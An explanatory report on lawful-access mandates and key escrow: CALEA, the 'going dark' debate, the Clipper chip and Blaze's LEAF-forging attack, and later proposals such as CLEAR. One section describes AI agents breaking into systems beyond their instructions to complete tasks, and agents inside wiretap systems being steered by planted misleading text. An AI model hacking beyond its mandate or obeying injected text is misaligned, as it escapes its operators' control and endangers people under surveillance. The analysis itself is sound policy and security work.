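# Mandated lawful-access systems as a target for AI agents

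## What lawful-access mandates require and why they attract attackers

Lawful access is access to communications or stored data by police and intelligence agencies acting under legal authority, such as a court order. A lawful-access mandate is a law or official order that requires a company to make such access technically possible. Telephone carriers in the United States have been under one since 1994, and governments have argued with the makers of phones and messaging apps for more than a decade about whether those companies should be too. Security researchers object that criminals and foreign spies will look for any way in that exists for the police. AI agents can search computer systems for weaknesses with little human help, so they may change who can look for these ways in and how much it costs.

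### Encryption and who holds the key

Encryption uses a procedure, called a cipher, and a secret number, called a key, to make data unreadable. The cipher can be public as long as the key stays secret. Anyone with the right key can turn the data back, and anyone without it has to try keys one after another. A key of n binary digits has 2^n possible values, so a key of 128 digits, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10^38, too many for any computer to try. So most arguments about police access are about who holds a key or who can reach the data while it is readable.

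Many email and cloud companies encrypt their customers' data but keep a key on their own servers, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025), so they can hand over readable copies when they receive a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, and the company that carries it has no key to surrender. This hides the content but usually not the metadata, which records who contacted whom and when. Locked phones pose the same problem for stored data because the passcode protects the key, and some phones erase the key after too many wrong guesses.

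### CALEA and the duty to build in a wiretap

The standard example of a mandate is the U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA. American law already required telephone companies to help with wiretaps. In 1970 a federal appeals court sided with a company that refused, and two months later Congress added a duty to assist to the wiretap statute. But no court had ruled on whether companies also had to build their networks so that they could help, as the House Judiciary Committee noted in *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994). For a long time nobody needed a ruling, because the old wired network had natural points where police could pick out one customer's line.

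Then the Bell telephone monopoly broke up, and mobile phones and features such as call forwarding spread. The FBI told Congress of 91 cases in which technology had hindered authorised surveillance and, when sceptics doubted the problem, reported 183. The largest group, 54 cases, involved mobile networks with too few ports for all the taps police wanted. In another 33, investigators could not capture the digits a suspect dialled at the same time as the sound of the call. The committee's list of categories does not include encryption.

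CALEA's answer was four capabilities that every carrier must have. On a court order or other lawful authorisation, it must be able to:

- isolate one subscriber's communications from everyone else's and let the government intercept them;
- supply call-identifying information, such as the numbers at each end;
- deliver both in a form that the government can carry to a place away from the carrier's premises;
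- do so unobtrusively, while protecting other people's communications and the secrecy of the surveillance.

CALEA requires carriers to support lawful interception, which is live wiretapping that a network operator carries out on an official order. Congress left the engineering to industry, so agencies may not dictate a design or forbid a new service. A carrier must decrypt communications only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The law exempts "information services", which include messaging software. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network, as the FCC recounts in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), but messaging apps remained exempt.

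### The "going dark" argument

The authorities have complained of that gap since 2014, when the FBI's director, James Comey, gave the speech *Going Dark*. He divided the problem into data in motion, which investigators want to intercept live, and data at rest on a phone or computer. He said a judge's order to a company with no means of interception may be "nothing more than a piece of paper". Apple and Google were then making encryption the default on their phones, and he warned that homicide cases could stall and child exploitation could go undiscovered. When others suggested that courts could order suspects to give up their passwords, he replied, reasonably, that a man facing thirty years for child pornography would prefer thirty days for contempt. He also rejected the term "back door", saying the FBI wanted a front door that the law would describe openly and engineers would design in from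 the start.

In the cases Comey described in detail, police did get the evidence, as he acknowledged. Text messages showed how a two-year-old in Los Angeles had died at her mother's hands, and data from a phone in Kansas cleared several teenagers of rape. These cases establish that phones matter to investigations, but not how often investigations fail because of encryption.

The European Commission's *Roadmap for lawful and effective access to data for law enforcement* (2025) makes a broader version of the same case. The Commission argues that terrorism, organised crime, online fraud, drug trafficking, child sexual abuse and ransomware all leave digital traces, and that investigators are losing access to them. About 97% of mobile messages now travel through apps, and between 60% and 80% of messaging apps use end-to-end encryption. Attempts to decrypt stored data succeed 15–20% of the time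 in some member states and more than 66% in others. Such a wide range suggests that a lack of money and skill is part of the problem, and the Commission itself cites limited expertise.

In 2015, American police encountered encryption in seven state and six federal wiretaps, according to Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016). In 2025, they encountered it in 229 state and 296 federal wiretaps, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. The share of authorised wiretaps that met encryption thus rose from 0.3% to 30%, and officials could not read the messages in 486 of the 525 cases in 2025. The true share may be higher, since prosecutors had sent no data on 329 of that year's wiretaps. The count also leaves out wiretaps that were never sought. Amy Hess of the FBI said that agents do not pursue a wiretap when they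 expect the target to use encryption, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015).

The FBI's count of locked phones is less reliable. In January 2018, Director Christopher Wray said encryption had kept the bureau out of 7,775 devices, a figure the digital-rights group EFF quotes in *Encryption and "Exceptional Access"* (2018). By May, the Washington Post was reporting a far lower number, as the cryptographer Bart Preneel notes in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (2026).

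The wiretap figures are the better evidence, and they support the authorities on the central point that encryption now often blocks the interception of content, which it rarely did ten years ago. The figures don't measure how many investigations fail as a result. Police can still turn to metadata, cloud backups or the phone itself.

FBI officials have kept to Comey's request. When Apple introduced end-to-end encryption for cloud backups, the bureau called for "lawful access by design", according to TechRadar's *FBI says Apple's new encryption launch is "deeply concerning"*. Tech Policy Press's *The FBI Wants You to Know It Has Not Changed Its Position* reports that Katie Noyes, an FBI section chief, told a United Nations forum that the bureau supports encryption but wants companies to manage it much as telecommunications companies do. The comparison is difficult because a telephone carrier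 can listen to calls as they cross its network, while end-to-end encryption is designed to prevent anyone between the sender and recipient from doing so. Access therefore has to come from somewhere else.

### Four kinds of access mechanism

An access mechanism is the technical part of a system that makes lawful access possible. Exceptional access, which is narrower and more disputed, is a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data that only its users could otherwise decrypt. Existing systems and proposals fall into four kinds.

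| Mechanism | Addition to the system | Who holds the power to use it | What an intruder would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrowed keys | A stored copy of each decryption key, or the means to rebuild it | The third party that keeps the store | The means to read any covered user's data, once the intruder also has the encrypted copy |
| Network wiretap interface | A function that copies one subscriber's traffic and sends it to an agency | The carrier's staff, on an official order | Live calls and unencrypted messages, call records, and the names of people under surveillance |
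| Weakened encryption | A cipher, key length or random-number generator that some outsiders can defeat | Anyone who knows the secret weakness or has enough computing power | The content of traffic from every product that uses it, with no need to break into the provider |
| Access through the device, app or provider | Scanning software, a special update, a key in the provider's hands, or a tool that exploits an existing flaw | The maker, the provider, or the agency with the tool | Content in readable form and, at worst, a channel into every customer's device |

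Key escrow had its major test in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip whose keys the government could recover. Weakened encryption differs from the other three because it has no gatekeeper who must be shown an order. In *Lawful access to encrypted data* (2026), Otmar Lendl of CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team, writes that weakening encryption is widely agreed to be the wrong approach. If a secret weakness leaks, everything that depends on the cipher becomes insecure at once. If the weakness is a short key, its designers have to guess how much computing power outsiders will be able to rent years later.

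The fourth kind is mixed. It includes client-side scanning, in which software checks content on the user's own device before encryption or after decryption, and lawful hacking, in which authorities with legal authorization use existing flaws to get into a target's device. Lawful hacking needs no new function in the product, but it gives the state a reason to want some flaws left open. The European Commission concedes that this can conflict with its own cybersecurity policy.

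### A flaw can go, a mandated function has to stay

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's rules forbid. The most valuable kind is a zero-day, which the maker does not yet know about or has not fixed. A vulnerability is gone once the maker repairs it and customers install the repair, but a lawful-access function remains because the law requires it. Engineers can correct mistakes in how they built the function, such as a missing password check, and secure the equipment around it. The carrier must still own a machine that secretly copies a subscriber's calls and sends them elsewhere.

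Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into at least eight American communications companies. The FCC stresses that the group exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, while the computer scientist Matt Blaze told Congress that CALEA had made the hack possible, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The FCC's account addresses how the intruders got in, and Blaze's addresses what was there for them to reach.

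A system that meets CALEA's four duties would also be a useful spying tool for an intruder, because it separates one person's communications from everybody else's, packages them for delivery and keeps the target unaware. A wiretap system also has to hold a record of whom the government is watching, which a foreign intelligence service might value above any single call. Lendl similarly argues that a company whose special key can open a suspect's phone can also open a politician's or a journalist's, which makes the systems that broker access a highly valuable target for attackers. He also counts police agencies as part of the new attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to get in. Some former officials share the worry. Preneel lists Michael McConnell and Michael Hayden, both former directors of the US National Security Agency, among the opponents of key escrow in 2015.

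Comey replied that attackers will exploit any weakness they find, and that a planned intercept function is safer than one improvised after an order arrives. This argument has some force for telephone networks. Carriers' engineers could listen to calls long before 1994, so a mandated interface should be compared with the access carriers would have had anyway. The argument is much weaker for end-to-end encryption, where the provider has no access to content unless a mandate creates it. The Congressional Research Service observes that researchers have yet to demonstrate a means of access that works only in lawful circumstances.

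### Three ways an AI agent can be involved

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. It might run a command, use the output to choose the next one, and repeat this for hours. Three situations matter for access mechanisms, and they call for different defences.

In the first case, an attacker such as a criminal group or an intelligence service picks the target and directs the agent, which does work that would otherwise require skilled people. The motive is old, but agents may change how many attackers are able to attempt this and how often they can repeat it.

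An agent can also exceed its instructions by breaking into a system because that helps it complete a legitimate task. Threats of prosecution do little to deter these break-ins, since no person decided on them. Governments already treat this as a problem. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" alongside Russian attacks on EU soil and wildfires.

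An agent may also work inside an access system, where a carrier might use it to process court orders or an agency might use it to sort intercepted messages. Such an agent doesn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because its employer has given it access. Under section 105 of CALEA, a tap within the carrier's switching premises can begin only with "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". The House Judiciary Committee wanted to keep police from switching on taps remotely, but on its natural reading the clause also keeps software from starting one alone. It is less clear what protection remains if an agent prepares every order and an employee approves hundreds at a time. An agent inside the system can also exceed its instructions, and an outsider may be able to direct it without breaking in, by planting misleading text in the material it reads.

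## The Clipper chip and its published flaw

The US government tried key escrow on a real product in 1993. In 1992 AT&T had announced the TSD-3600, a box that plugged into a telephone between the handset and the base and encrypted calls to anyone with a matching box. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the federal government's public cipher, and officials worried that criminals would buy it. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up a replacement that police could decrypt, and AT&T agreed to switch. In return, the government promised large purchases. A briefing paper from early 1993, published by the privacy group EPIC, put the order at 9,000 devices for about $9 million.

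Officials in the Clinton administration saw three options, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). They could do nothing and risk losing wiretaps to encryption, promote weak encryption and leave everyone's data poorly protected, or promote strong encryption with escrowed keys. They chose escrow and hoped it would also shrink the market for products without it. The White House announced the plan in April 1993. The following February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies, issued it as the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). Use of the standard was voluntary, even for federal agencies.

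### A secret cipher and a key for every chip

The NSA developed the standard's cipher, Skipjack, which used an 80-bit key. DES keys had 56 bits, so trying every Skipjack key would take 2^24 (about 17 million) times as many attempts. The NSA kept Skipjack secret and allowed it only inside tamper-resistant chips. The chip for telephones was called Clipper, and a fuller version for computers was called Capstone.

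The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was kept secret to protect the escrow system. Anyone who knew the cipher could build a device that used it without giving the government a key, as NIST explained in its notice adopting the standard, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). NIST also estimated in the notice that the chip's casing would hold off a specialised laboratory with $1 million to $4 million to spend for one to four years, which is not long for a national standard. A few outside experts with security clearances examined Skipjack and found no significant risk of a hidden weakness, but they had limited time, and other researchers could not check their work.

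Each call used three keys. The two devices agreed on a fresh session key, which encrypted the conversation. Every chip also held a permanent unit key of its own and a family key that all the chips shared. The government kept copies of the unit keys.

No single agency held a whole unit key in its safes. The system split each one into two components, K1 and K2, so that

unit key = K1 ⊕ K2.

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which compares two binary strings digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If K1 is random, K2 alone is consistent with all 2^80 possible unit keys, so a thief who stole only one component would still have to search all of them. NIST held one component and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division held the other.

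*Key Escrowing Today* (1994), by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, gives the fullest account of the procedure. Smid ran the escrow programme at NIST, and Denning was one of the outside reviewers. Officers from both agencies had to be present in a secure room while a technician programmed the chips. They carried the encrypted components back on floppy disks in tamper-evident packages and locked them in safes that took two people to open. The weak spot was the programming room, where a single workstation generated whole unit keys before splitting them. NIST acknowledged that two-party control depended on administrative rules and was not built into the chip.

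### The Law Enforcement Access Field

To use a unit key, a wiretapper had to identify the chip on the line and obtain the session key. Each device therefore began a call by sending a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.

| Part of the LEAF | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | 32 bits | Tells investigators which unit key to request |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Opens the call, once investigators have the unit key |
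| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect a false or altered LEAF |

The chip then encrypted the whole block with the family key. To stop people from leaving the LEAF out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it accepted a LEAF that matched the current session key.

An authorised wiretap would have gone as follows:

1. Agents obtained a court order, and the telephone company routed the suspect's line to a monitoring site.
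2. A special computer there, the decrypt processor, opened the LEAF with the family key and displayed the chip identifier.
3. The agents sent the identifier to both escrow agencies with a certificate of their legal authority, and a government attorney confirmed that the wiretap was lawful.
4. Two officers from each agency brought its component to the site by hand, and the processor combined the components into the unit key.
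5. The unit key decrypted the session key, which decrypted both sides of the call.
6. When the order expired, the agents erased the unit key and sent the escrow agencies a confirmation.

The designers wanted a later, automated version to deliver keys within two hours. The sixth step mattered because the unit key never changed, so anyone who kept a copy could decrypt any recording of that device's calls, past or future. When one industry group objected, NIST replied that future chips could include a technical limit.

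### What Blaze found

Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs. After he and a colleague posted a sober summary of an NSA briefing online, the agency invited him to its headquarters. He left with prototypes of a plug-in computer card containing the Capstone chip and permission to publish whatever he learned. The phone boxes were hard to experiment with, but the card accepted commands from any program he wrote.

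Blaze set out to learn how the chip made its users send a genuine LEAF. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reports that the obvious tricks failed. The card rejected a LEAF left over from an earlier session and a LEAF with any single bit changed. But the receiving chip could only test the checksum, because it had no copy of the sender's unit key and so could not decrypt the session key inside the LEAF to see whether it was the right one.

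A 16-bit checksum has 2^16 = 65,536 possible values. A random 128-bit string therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and a sender could try random strings on their own card until one did. Blaze's card took about 38 milliseconds per try, which gives an expected search time of

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

The search could also run on several machines at once, so sixty cards would find a passing string in under 45 seconds on average. Blaze built the search into a small file-encryption program, which worked exactly like the approved version apart from a delay of 30 to 50 minutes.

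The flaw let a user keep Skipjack's protection while sending a LEAF that was useless to the police. The person at the other end could use an ordinary device and would not notice. A wiretapper who decrypted the false LEAF would find a valid checksum, but random digits in place of the chip identifier and session key. The flaw did not give anyone access to other people's calls, and Blaze pointed out that it arguably made users safer, since the LEAF could itself be attacked.

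Two people who both modified their software could skip the search and leave out the LEAF. Denning and Smid considered this a minor problem because such a pair could use another encryption product instead. The false LEAF was worse for the government because only one party had to cheat. Blaze also expected someone to package the trick as a software patch that people with no special skill could install.

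A 32-bit checksum would have stopped the search, because one card at the same speed would have needed about five years. But the LEAF had no room for one. According to a NIST fact sheet that Ferguson (1994) reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, industry's communications engineers at first opposed any checksum, because a transmission error in the LEAF could stop a call from working. They accepted one if the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits and the chip identifier took 32, which the designers had increased from 25 to allow for several manufacturers. That left 16 bits for the checksum.

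Blaze's other remedies all had drawbacks. If the chip took two seconds to check a LEAF, the search would last a day and a half, but every legitimate call would start late. If the chip locked itself after too many bad LEAFs, an attacker could disable it by putting noise on the line. His cleverest suggestion was to put only 64 bits of the session key in the LEAF and use the space for the other 16 to lengthen the checksum. The police would then have to guess the missing bits, which he thought would take good hardware a few seconds.

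### The government's reply

The *New York Times* reported the discovery at the top of its front page. The government responded in June 1994 with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. NIST correctly said that the finding did not weaken anyone's privacy. It added that the designers had known users could defeat the access feature with enough time and effort, and the fact sheet stated that they had "fully understood" such attacks from the start.

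The reply was sound for telephone calls. A 42-minute delay is too long for connecting a call (NIST quoted 28 minutes, from Blaze's draft), and Blaze himself had written that the delay ruled out live conversation. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's phone device offered no way to test LEAFs and timed out if it did not receive a valid one quickly. An AT&T spokesman similarly said, in an article archived by EFF, that users could access the LEAF on the card but not on the phone.

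The defence was weaker for email and stored files, where a delay of that length may not matter. For these uses, the government relied on changes to the production cards, including a counter that would pause or lock a card after too many faulty LEAFs. Blaze had called this remedy hard to engineer reliably.

NIST also argued that anyone trying to escape a wiretap would pick an easier method, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. That is probably true, but it was also the critics' main objection to the project. One industry organisation and twenty individuals had told NIST that criminals were unlikely to use the chip, and NIST had answered only that the administration wanted escrowed devices to spread. The plan could work only if escrowed devices became so common that criminals used them without thinking.

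### Why the chip failed

Clipper devices never became common. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the chip, a telephone security device that cost over $1,000. The National Research Council found that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units in the series by early 1996, some of them without a Clipper chip. The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to the caption of a photograph titled *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. At that rate, the running cost would have exceeded $1,000 per device per year even if every unit sold had contained a Clipper chip.

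Blaze doubts that his paper was the main reason Clipper failed. By the 1990s ordinary software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost, but Clipper required special hardware and a growing database of keys, which he considered a very attractive target for eavesdroppers.

The public was hostile to Clipper before anyone found a flaw in it. NIST received comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all opposed to the standard. EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of these, so the response was partly the product of a campaign, but many of the complaints were specific. Commenters objected that nobody outside government could examine the cipher, and that NIST had proposed the standard before anyone had named the escrow agents. Two hundred individuals wanted a guarantee that the government would not go on to ban other encryption. NIST replied that the administration would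 not propose new laws to limit encryption. This may have reassured some of them, but it also left buyers free to ignore the chip.

Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* describes the chip as defunct by 1996. Officials promoted other forms of escrow for a few more years, then gave up and relaxed the export rules they had used as leverage. NIST withdrew the standard in 2015.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, the first time it had released a cipher for commercial use, according to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998). The department wanted companies to make software that worked with its own security cards, descendants of the one Blaze had tested. *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier, 1998) concluded that the NSA could get such software only by declassifying the cipher. NIST had called a secret cipher "essential to the effectiveness of the key escrow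 solution" in 1994, but after the release anyone could write a program that used Skipjack without sending a LEAF.

Police wiretaps kept working for years after the Clipper chip was abandoned. Blaze noted in 2011 that investigators had encountered encryption in six of the previous year's 3,194 wiretaps, and that it had not stopped them in any of the six. Preneel quotes a former NSA chief who said in 2015 that the agency had "mastered the problem we created by the lack of the Clipper Chip", partly through metadata and bulk collection. Blaze's reassurance looks dated given the wiretap figures for 2025, at least for live interception.

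Clipper supports a fairly narrow lesson about secret designs. The NSA had great expertise and classified nearly every detail, yet Blaze, an outsider, found a way around the access control using a prototype card the agency had given him. He credits Ken Shirriff, who had suggested in an online forum in January 1994 that the checksum might be open to guessing. The checksum's published length was enough to raise the suspicion, and the card let Blaze confirm that there was no other check. If the designers had known all along, as NIST maintained, secrecy had only hidden the weakness from everyone else. Blaze's work did not test whether a thief could have stolen the escrowed keys, and the chip never had enough users to make stealing them worthwhile.

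## Key escrow after Clipper: expert objections and redesigned systems

The US government continued to pursue key escrow for a time after giving up on the Clipper chip. By the end of 1996, officials wanted private companies to hold the keys and ordinary software to handle encryption. Commerce Department rules gave keyholders two hours to answer a police request, at any time of day, and a British proposal allowed one hour. Eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, responded in May 1997 with *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They analysed what governments had asked for, which was fast and covert access to calls as well as stored files, rather than any particular product. They concluded that any such system would need a secret key, or a collection of keys, that somebody must guard for years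 and also keep readily accessible.

Experts who objected to key escrow accepted that businesses sometimes want spare keys, since a firm may need to open the files of an employee who has left. But nobody needs a spare key to a phone call, because two devices that lose a key can agree on another. A firm's administrator also tends to know the person asking for the spare, and the owner of the files can complain. A police escrow service would handle requests from strangers without telling the owner, who is the person most likely to notice misuse.

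Most of the group reunited in 2015, when Comey and the British prime minister, David Cameron, were again asking for access. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) applied the old objections to messaging apps and smartphones. Some of these objections follow from the definition of escrow, while others are engineers' judgements about how such a system would turn out.

### Forward secrecy and the escrowed key

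Many escrow designs after Clipper used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. The sender's device encrypts each message with a new session key, then encrypts that session key twice, once with the recipient's public key and once with the escrow agent's, and sends both copies with the message. The agent doesn't have to store millions of session keys, but its single private key can decrypt every message. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues called this one of the simplest designs and one of the least resilient to mistakes. Several commercial products already worked almost exactly this way.

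Modern messaging apps use forward secrecy, so no long-term key can decrypt past traffic. Two devices agree on a new key for each call or message and delete it afterwards, and they use their long-term keys only to prove who they are. If a spy records someone's encrypted traffic for five years and then steals that person's long-term key, the recordings stay unreadable because the keys that would decrypt them no longer exist. But if every message had also carried a copy of its key encrypted for an escrow agent, a spy who stole the agent's private key could read all five years of traffic.

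This argument does not depend on any past incident. If the police can decrypt last year's messages, then the means to decrypt them exists, and a thief can take it. But the argument does not apply to a locked phone, because the owner needs the stored data to remain readable. It also concerns past messages, and a system that began saving keys only after a court order would leave messages sent before the order safe.

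Abelson and colleagues raised a related objection in 2015. Many apps use authenticated encryption, in which the same temporary key encrypts a message and lets the recipient check that nobody has altered it. Because of this design, an agency that obtains the key can forge messages as well as read them. Abelson and colleagues note that apps could avoid this by going back to separate keys for the two jobs, but that would double the computation and create more opportunities for mistakes.

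### Complexity

An escrow agent has two hours to respond to a request. It must check that the officer and the court order are genuine, that the order covers this user and this data, and that it has not expired. Then it must recover the key, deliver it to the right people and keep a record that auditors can trust. In 1997 the United States had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might send requests, and the world had over 800 encryption products for the agents to support. Abelson and colleagues also noted that a thief who obtained an officer's electronic signature key could use it to forge requests for everybody else's keys.

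When the experts raised their objections, researchers had already found weaknesses in most proposed escrow schemes, including Clipper. One of those experts, Ross Anderson, had found flaws in a British government protocol. These cases make it reasonable to expect flaws in the next design too, but the sample is small and old.

Serious flaws can survive for years in widely studied security software. A missing check in OpenSSL, the program that about two-thirds of websites used to encrypt their traffic, went unnoticed for two years and left 17% of websites open to data theft. Cryptographers published a well-known login protocol in 1978, and nobody found its flaw until 1995. Neither example shows how many more flaws an access requirement would add, but Abelson and colleagues expect escrow to be worse than ordinary software because the police would use it in secret, which makes testing harder.

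### Concentrated targets, with a worked example

"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) argues that thieves could reach a store of escrowed keys. It cites the 2011 theft from the security company RSA of secret values that protected its customers' login tokens, and the theft of federal personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Chinese agents also broke into Google's database of surveillance targets. These cases show that capable organisations can lose their most sensitive records, but none involved an escrow store. Since no government has run escrow for the general public on a large scale, nobody has measured how often thieves would succeed.

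The usual remedy is to split each key between two holders, as the Clipper programme did. Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that both happen in the same year is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

But somebody has to combine the halves before the police can use the key. If the place where that happens also has a 2% chance of a break-in, an intruder can get whole keys either there or by robbing both holders. The total is

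1 − (1 − 0.0004) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.0204, or about 2.04%.

| Arrangement | Chance in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One holder keeps whole keys | 2% | 18.3% |
| Two holders, and nobody ever combines the halves | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Two holders and one assembly point | 2.04% | 18.6% |

With an assembly point, where both halves of a key are together, the split system is slightly more likely to fail than a single holder. Clipper had two assembly points, the workstation that generated the keys and the processor that rebuilt them for a wiretap. It is also optimistic to assume that break-ins at the two holders are independent. If one in four break-ins at the first holder also reached the second, perhaps because both ran the same software, the chance of losing both halves would be 0.5% instead of 0.04%.

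The table doesn't show the size of the loss. An intruder at the assembly point sees only the keys that pass through while he is there, but one who breaks into both holders gets every stored key, so splitting can still prevent the worst outcome. Some cryptographic methods also let each holder apply its share separately, so that the master key never exists in one place. An intruder at the combining machine would then get only the data the police had requested. The 2% in every row is a guess, and AI agents could raise it by making break-ins easier.

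Abelson and colleagues made the point about assembly in 1997, and added that splitting a key in half at least doubles the escrow agents' costs. In 2015 they went further, saying that the demand for rapid access would make it impractical to split keys or keep them offline. That judgement concerns live messages and seems too strong for a seized phone, which can sit in an evidence room for weeks.

### Many governments

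Abelson and colleagues thought that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. A French company would have little reason to buy a product that gave the US government access. For a message between the United States and China, both governments might demand a copy of the key. Foreign visitors' phones would lack a key that the FBI installed in every phone sold in America. If the United States installed one on visitors' phones at the airport, Americans abroad would have to let other countries' border guards load software onto their phones.

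These political forecasts are plausible. The US president, vice-president and director of national intelligence have since objected to Britain's orders to Apple over encrypted cloud backups, according to *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026).

These objections don't prove that safe access is impossible. Monteiro quotes the computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum, who wrote in 2019 that nobody had shown that every useful form of access creates unacceptable risk. FBI Director Christopher Wray was more optimistic. Preneel quotes his 2018 remark that a country able to develop driverless cars should surely be able to design secure devices that open for a court order. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) instead compares lawful access to a system for controlling every airliner from the ground. Such a system would be useful in a hijacking, but nobody takes the idea seriously because it would be so complex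 and a failure so dangerous.

### CLEAR

The best-known attempt came from Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft. His scheme, CLEAR, covered only locked phones. Each phone would store a copy of its own disk-encryption key, encrypted with the manufacturer's public key. Police with a court order would make the phone display the encrypted copy and send it to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it in specially protected hardware and return the decrypted key. The phone would then unlock and permanently stop accepting changes to its memory. This would preserve the evidence but make the phone unusable for its owner, who would almost certainly notice.

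Ozzie presented CLEAR to a group of experts at Columbia University in 2017, and the computer scientist Eran Tromer found a flaw during the meeting. CLEAR did not check that the locked key on a phone's screen belonged to that phone. A criminal who wanted to open a victim's phone could let the police seize a different phone, specially prepared to display the victim's locked key. The police would obtain the unlocked key in good faith and enter it, and the prepared phone would pass it to the criminal. *Wired* later reported that Ozzie felt he had begun to change the debate. Steven Bellovin, who attended the meeting, objected in *Ray Ozzie's Proposal* (2018) and drew the opposite conclusion from it.

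A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had by then published a framework for judging such proposals. The committee did not evaluate any technical design. It wrote a set of questions for policymakers, and Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*, put seven of them to CLEAR:

- Would it give the authorities access at the scale and speed they want?
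- How would it affect the security of the data, and cybersecurity in general?
- How would it affect privacy, civil liberties and human rights?
- What would it do to commerce and innovation?
- What would it cost, and who would pay?
- Does it fit existing law and the government's other priorities?
- What would happen internationally?

The authors could not answer many of the questions because Ozzie had published so little detail, and their verdict was that "there is simply no there there". Their firmer answers were mixed. A suspect could defeat CLEAR by installing an app that encrypted the phone's data a second time. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's private key could open any of its phones that they physically held. But the authors granted that destroying the phone would discourage secret searches at borders. They expected checking requests from around the world to be the largest running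 cost, and noted that a single wiretap under CALEA cost the authorities an average of $2,200 in 2006.

That judgement is fair for a sketch, and Ozzie did not claim his plan was much more. He replied on Twitter, "This isn't The Answer, nor is there one". Stanford CIS (2018) wished he would say so more loudly, because officials were likely to present the plan as the answer. Monteiro reports that the US Attorney General later cited it in a speech.

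### Savage's waiting period

In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a more careful design. The phone would save a copy of the user's passcode in a component that it can write to but not read. To retrieve the passcode, police would need the manufacturer's authorisation for that particular phone and would have to hold the phone for an extended period before the mechanism worked. The wait is meant to stop anyone from opening a phone while its owner is briefly away from it or at passport control. The phone would also display a notice when it next started, so the owner would learn of the access.

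Savage's design largely answers the worry about concentrated targets, because there is no master key and a thief with stolen credentials would also need to have each phone in hand. Savage outlined some defences against Tromer's attack but did not build them into a complete protocol.

Phone makers already guard a signing key that marks software updates as genuine, and a thief who stole it could prepare malicious software that phones would accept. Ozzie and Savage both argued that protecting an unlocking key would add little to this existing risk. *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* (2018), an Ars Technica op-ed by the same five experts who had analysed CLEAR, counters that a company might sign updates once a month but would have to unlock phones every day, so more employees would need access. The FBI's corrected count of locked phones was between one and two thousand, by Monteiro's account. If that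 is typical of a year, the bureau alone would send three to five requests a day. The National Academies committee observed that a thief with an unlocking key gets data at once, while a thief with a signing key still has to launch an attack. The Cato Institute added that misuse of a signing key tends to come to light because others can find the bad update, but misuse of a decryption key may leave no trace.

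Savage replied that several employees should have to act together and that reports of each access should be published. Mayank Varia, a cryptographer, suggested handling unlock requests in batches, on the same schedule as updates. Batching weakens the objection about daily use, as Monteiro says, but does not address the other two. It might also make detectives wait a month for an answer they had hoped to get in hours.

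### The Carnegie group's narrower question

In 2018, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Princeton University convened a working group with members from both sides of the dispute. They included a former general counsel of the FBI, a former deputy director of the NSA, civil rights advocates, and Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, who co-wrote the 2015 paper. *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019) records how the group narrowed the problem to something they could discuss. They set aside foreign intelligence, then messages in transit, then laptops and cloud storage. That left phones in police custody. The escrowed key would stay on the phone and nobody could extract it remotely, so an intruder might open the phones in his possession, but not many phones at once.

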